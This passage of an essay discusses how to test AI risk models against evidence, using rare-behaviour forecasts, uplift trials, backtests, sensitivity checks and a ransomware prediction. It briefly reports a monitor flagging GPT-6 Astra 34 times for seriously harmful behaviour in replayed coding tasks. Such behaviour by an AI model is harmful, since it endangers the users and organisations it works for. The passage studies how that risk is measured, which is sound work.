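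The first argument works only if modellers say in advance which result would count against their model. Murray and colleagues describe their published estimates as illustrative and warn readers not to treat them as a forecast. This caution is justified, but it means next year's crime figures cannot refute the estimates. The second argument supports using a model to compare options, but not to conclude that a risk is within a tolerance, because a wrong estimate stated with confidence could be worse than admitting ignorance.

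### From test behaviour to behaviour in use

Modellers can check predictions about an AI system's behaviour much sooner than predictions about harm, because people use popular systems millions of times a day. But a test covers far fewer uses, so a behaviour that never appears in 1,000 test prompts may appear every day after release.

In 2025 Anthropic published a method for forecasting such rare behaviours. Researchers estimate the probability that the model responds harmfully to each test prompt. The highest of these probabilities tends to rise in a regular pattern as the number of prompts grows, so they can extrapolate to the number expected after release. In a simplified, invented example, the most dangerous of 1,000 prompts produces a harmful answer once in 100,000 tries, and the most dangerous of 10,000 does so once in 10,000. If each tenfold increase in prompts keeps raising the probability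 tenfold, the most dangerous of a million prompts would produce a harmful answer once in 100 tries. If the probability rises only fivefold each time, the figure would be once in 400, and a small error in the assumed rate matters more with each further tenfold increase in prompts.

This kind of forecast also assumes that the test prompts resemble what users will write. Replaying real tasks, as OpenAI did with its employees' Codex tasks, makes that assumption safer. In that replay, GPT-6 Astra was flagged 34 times for seriously harmful behaviour, and this count can be checked against later use. If the replay was accurate, the same number of new tasks of the same kind would usually produce between about 20 and 50 flags, allowing for chance. A count of 100 would show that the replay had underestimated the rate.

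The comparison would be fair only if OpenAI used the same monitor both times and the mix of tasks stayed similar. Even a perfect match would confirm only how often the monitor flags behaviour. How often that behaviour harms anyone depends on a further chain of steps and would need a separate estimate.

### How a gain can shrink along a chain

Software development is a well-measured example of such a chain. In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. A forecaster who assumed that releases would grow as fast as coding activity would have predicted about twice as many releases as there were.

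A simple bottleneck could explain the gap. Suppose coding takes a share f of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part s times as fast. If nothing else changes, the number of releases rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If coding is 36% of the work and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, releases rise by 30%. The 2.8 comes from a 180% increase in activity, which is the top of a range and not quite the same as an increase in speed, so this shows only that the figures are compatible with a bottleneck.

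The same formula may help explain the phishing data. If writing emails is 10% of a phishing group's work and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, the group can run only 7% more campaigns. If AI makes 90% of the work 2.8 times as fast, the group can run 2.4 times as many. So a capability that made little difference for years could matter a great deal once AI handles most of the other steps.

In a risk model, this kind of shrinkage mainly affects the number of attempts. The chance of success is different because the probabilities of the steps multiply. If AI doubles the success rate of one step and the others stay the same, the success rate of the whole attack also doubles. A modeller who applied a general discount from the coding study to every factor would therefore underestimate some of them.

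### Predictions registered before a trial

Modellers can publish the result they expect from an uplift trial before it begins. Murray and colleagues think this may be the least noisy check available to them, and they hope to take part in such a trial.

A trial could help settle a disagreement between two groups of experts in the Cybench pilot. They estimated the chance of successfully deploying malware with an AI system that solves the hardest puzzle, and one group put it at 72% and the other at 38%. Suppose 40 volunteers attempt a safe version of this step with such a system. The first estimate implies about 29 successes and the second about 15. If 26 volunteers succeed, that result is about 240 times as likely under the first estimate as under the second. If 22 succeed, the result is unlikely under both estimates, and the modellers should look for a mistake that the two groups share.

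Modellers need to register a prediction for participants without AI as well as for those with it. In the Cambridge biology trial, the planners expected the group without AI to succeed at nearly three times the rate it did.

Trials could also compare methods of prediction. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post about SaferAI's models, doubted that estimates built up from benchmark tasks would beat the simpler approach of having experts learn everything known about an AI system and then estimate the yearly risk directly. If experts using each method predicted the results of the same ten trials, comparing their errors would show which method works better, at least for the steps in those trials.

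The main limitation of laboratory trials is that they cannot test every part of a risk model. A trial can test the chance that a step succeeds, but not how many criminals will try or how much their victims will lose. Some steps cannot be tested either. For example, Murray and colleagues note that nobody can run a realistic trial in which elite state hackers attack espionage targets.

### Backtests on threat data

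In a backtest, modellers give a model only the information available at an earlier date and compare its prediction with what happened next. Phishing would be a good first case. SaferAI's simulated experts expected the AI of October 2025 to increase damage more in the phishing scenario than in any other, while Lukošiūtė and Swanda found little change in phishing reports after ChatGPT. These findings are compatible because they concern different years and different measures. But a phishing model that used 2022 crime figures and ChatGPT's abilities should predict only a small rise in reports for 2023. If it predicts a large one, it probably also overstates the effect of later systems.

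Simulated experts complicate such a test. The training data of a language model that finished training in 2025 includes text about the cybercrime of 2023, so its predictions for that year may be based partly on reports of what happened. Modellers would need a language model whose training ended before the period in question, or human experts who had not already seen the answer and agreed not to look it up.

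Backtests are better at catching large errors than at confirming that a model is accurate, because the quality of the statistics limits what they can detect. If sources' estimates of damage differ by a factor of three, a backtest can show that a model was wrong to predict a tenfold rise when damage stayed flat, but it cannot distinguish a doubling from no change.

### Sensitivity, rankings and agreement between models

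Some checks, such as sensitivity analysis, do not require data on real outcomes. Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's result changes when one input changes. If doubling an input barely affects the result, a rough estimate of that input is enough.

Murray and colleagues found that the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage contributed about equally to the uncertainty in their cyber models, and that fixing any one of them left much of it in place. If the four were independent and equally uncertain on a logarithmic scale, measuring one perfectly would remove a quarter of the variance, which would make the typical error in the result only 13% smaller. Modellers would have to improve several inputs to reduce the uncertainty much.

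Sensitivity analysis covers only what is already in the model. For example, nobody could have found the pathway behind the Hugging Face breach by varying the number of criminal groups.

Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether a model ranks its inputs in the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates. A stable order shows that the model is coherent, though not that it is right. Rankings can be enough for some decisions. Suppose one model estimates that three safeguards would prevent $60 million, $40 million and $10 million of damage a year, while another estimates $6 million, $4 million and $1 million. If all three cost the same and a company can afford only one, it should choose the first under either model. But it still cannot tell whether that safeguard is enough to meet its risk tolerance. Rankings can also agree by chance. Two random rankings would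 match one time in six for three safeguards and one time in 120 for five.

Agreement between models is more informative if their builders worked differently. Suppose two models each have an 80% chance of being right about whether a risk exceeds a tolerance, and both conclude that it does. Analysts who started from even odds can be 94% confident if the models' errors are independent, but only 86% confident if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, which is little better than the 80% they would get from one model. Correlated errors are likely at present because modellers rely on the same few benchmarks and the same small pool of experts.

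Models can also agree because they leave out the same scenarios. Jackson and colleagues warn that models covering only a few scenarios may give a lower limit on the total risk. A lower limit can show that the risk is already too high, but agreement between two such models cannot show that a system is safe.

### SaferAI's ransomware prediction

Crime data could eventually test one of SaferAI's predictions. One of Murray and colleagues' models shows a substantial increase in double-extortion attacks, in which criminals both steal and encrypt a victim's data. They expect each criminal group to carry out more of these attacks once AI systems saturate BountyBench, and they think the increase should be large enough for threat-intelligence firms to see. They did not give a figure or a date.

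It is unclear whether the condition has been met. Murray and colleagues define saturation as reliably completing every task, and the best result they used in October 2025 was 12.5% of tasks. At its launch, *BountyBench* reported much higher scores for separate jobs, such as 90% for repairing known flaws. The 12.5% figure is presumably lower because it is hard to find a flaw without being told where to look. The leading 2026 systems have no public scores on this benchmark, so the best evidence comes from other tests. GPT-6 Astra's perfect record on the Zero Energy range suggests that such systems would do far better than those of 2025, but Astra failed most of the hard challenges on FrontierCyber.

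Even a perfect score would not show when criminal use would begin. Criminals may have to wait until they can bypass a closed system's safeguards, or until someone releases an equally capable model for download. For The Last Ones, an equally capable downloadable model appeared after about three months.

The available threat data are suggestive at most. Anthropic studied actors who used AI for cyber operations and found that the share it rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study period to 56% in the second. The growth was concentrated in some of the most harmful activities, including moving between machines inside a network, which is also one of the steps where AI helps attackers most in SaferAI's models. But these figures describe what attackers use AI for, not how many attacks each group carries out.

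Discussing the security company Black Kite's 2026 report, its research chief, Dikbiyik, says ransomware is accelerating. He adds that every earlier report found a similar pattern, in which the criminal ecosystem grew, split into more groups and became harder to judge from victim counts. This growth began before capable AI agents existed, so it is weak evidence that they caused the latest increase.

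If groups split, a correct prediction could look wrong. Suppose 10 groups carry out 200 attacks each, or 2,000 in total. The next year, the same criminals operate as 20 groups with 125 attacks each. The total has risen by 25%, but the number of attacks per group has fallen by more than a third. A change of method could have a similar effect. Murray and colleagues note that the Cl0p group, once known for double extortion, now increasingly steals data without encrypting anything, so many of its attacks would no longer be counted.

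The share of attacks that involve AI does not show whether AI has increased the number of attacks either. Safe Security's *Emerging Threats in Cybersecurity* cites an analysis of more than 2,800 incidents as evidence that AI underpins most ransomware campaigns. Socket's *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* objects that the paper carried a university's prestige without independent validation, and that one of its authors came from a company with a commercial interest. Even if the 80% figure were correct, it would show only that criminals use AI widely, and they might be using it to carry out the same number of attacks with less effort.

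Criminals may also be slow to respond to advances in AI. According to *Beyond the Hype*, published by the British security think tank RUSI, most cybercriminals copy others and see little reason to change a method that still makes money. Past innovation in ransomware came largely from new business strategies rather than better technology. If that remains true, a large gain in AI's hacking ability could have little effect for some time on how many attacks each group carries out.

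Murray and colleagues could make the prediction testable by specifying the starting date, the deadline, the size of the increase and what counts as a group. They could also name a comparison, such as a type of attack for which their models predict little change. If ransomware attacks per group rose by 60% and the comparison attacks rose by 20%, ransomware attacks would have risen by about a third relative to the comparison (1.6/1.2 ≈ 1.33). This relative increase is more plausibly due to AI than the full 60%, because it excludes the effects of changes in policing or reporting that affect both types equally.
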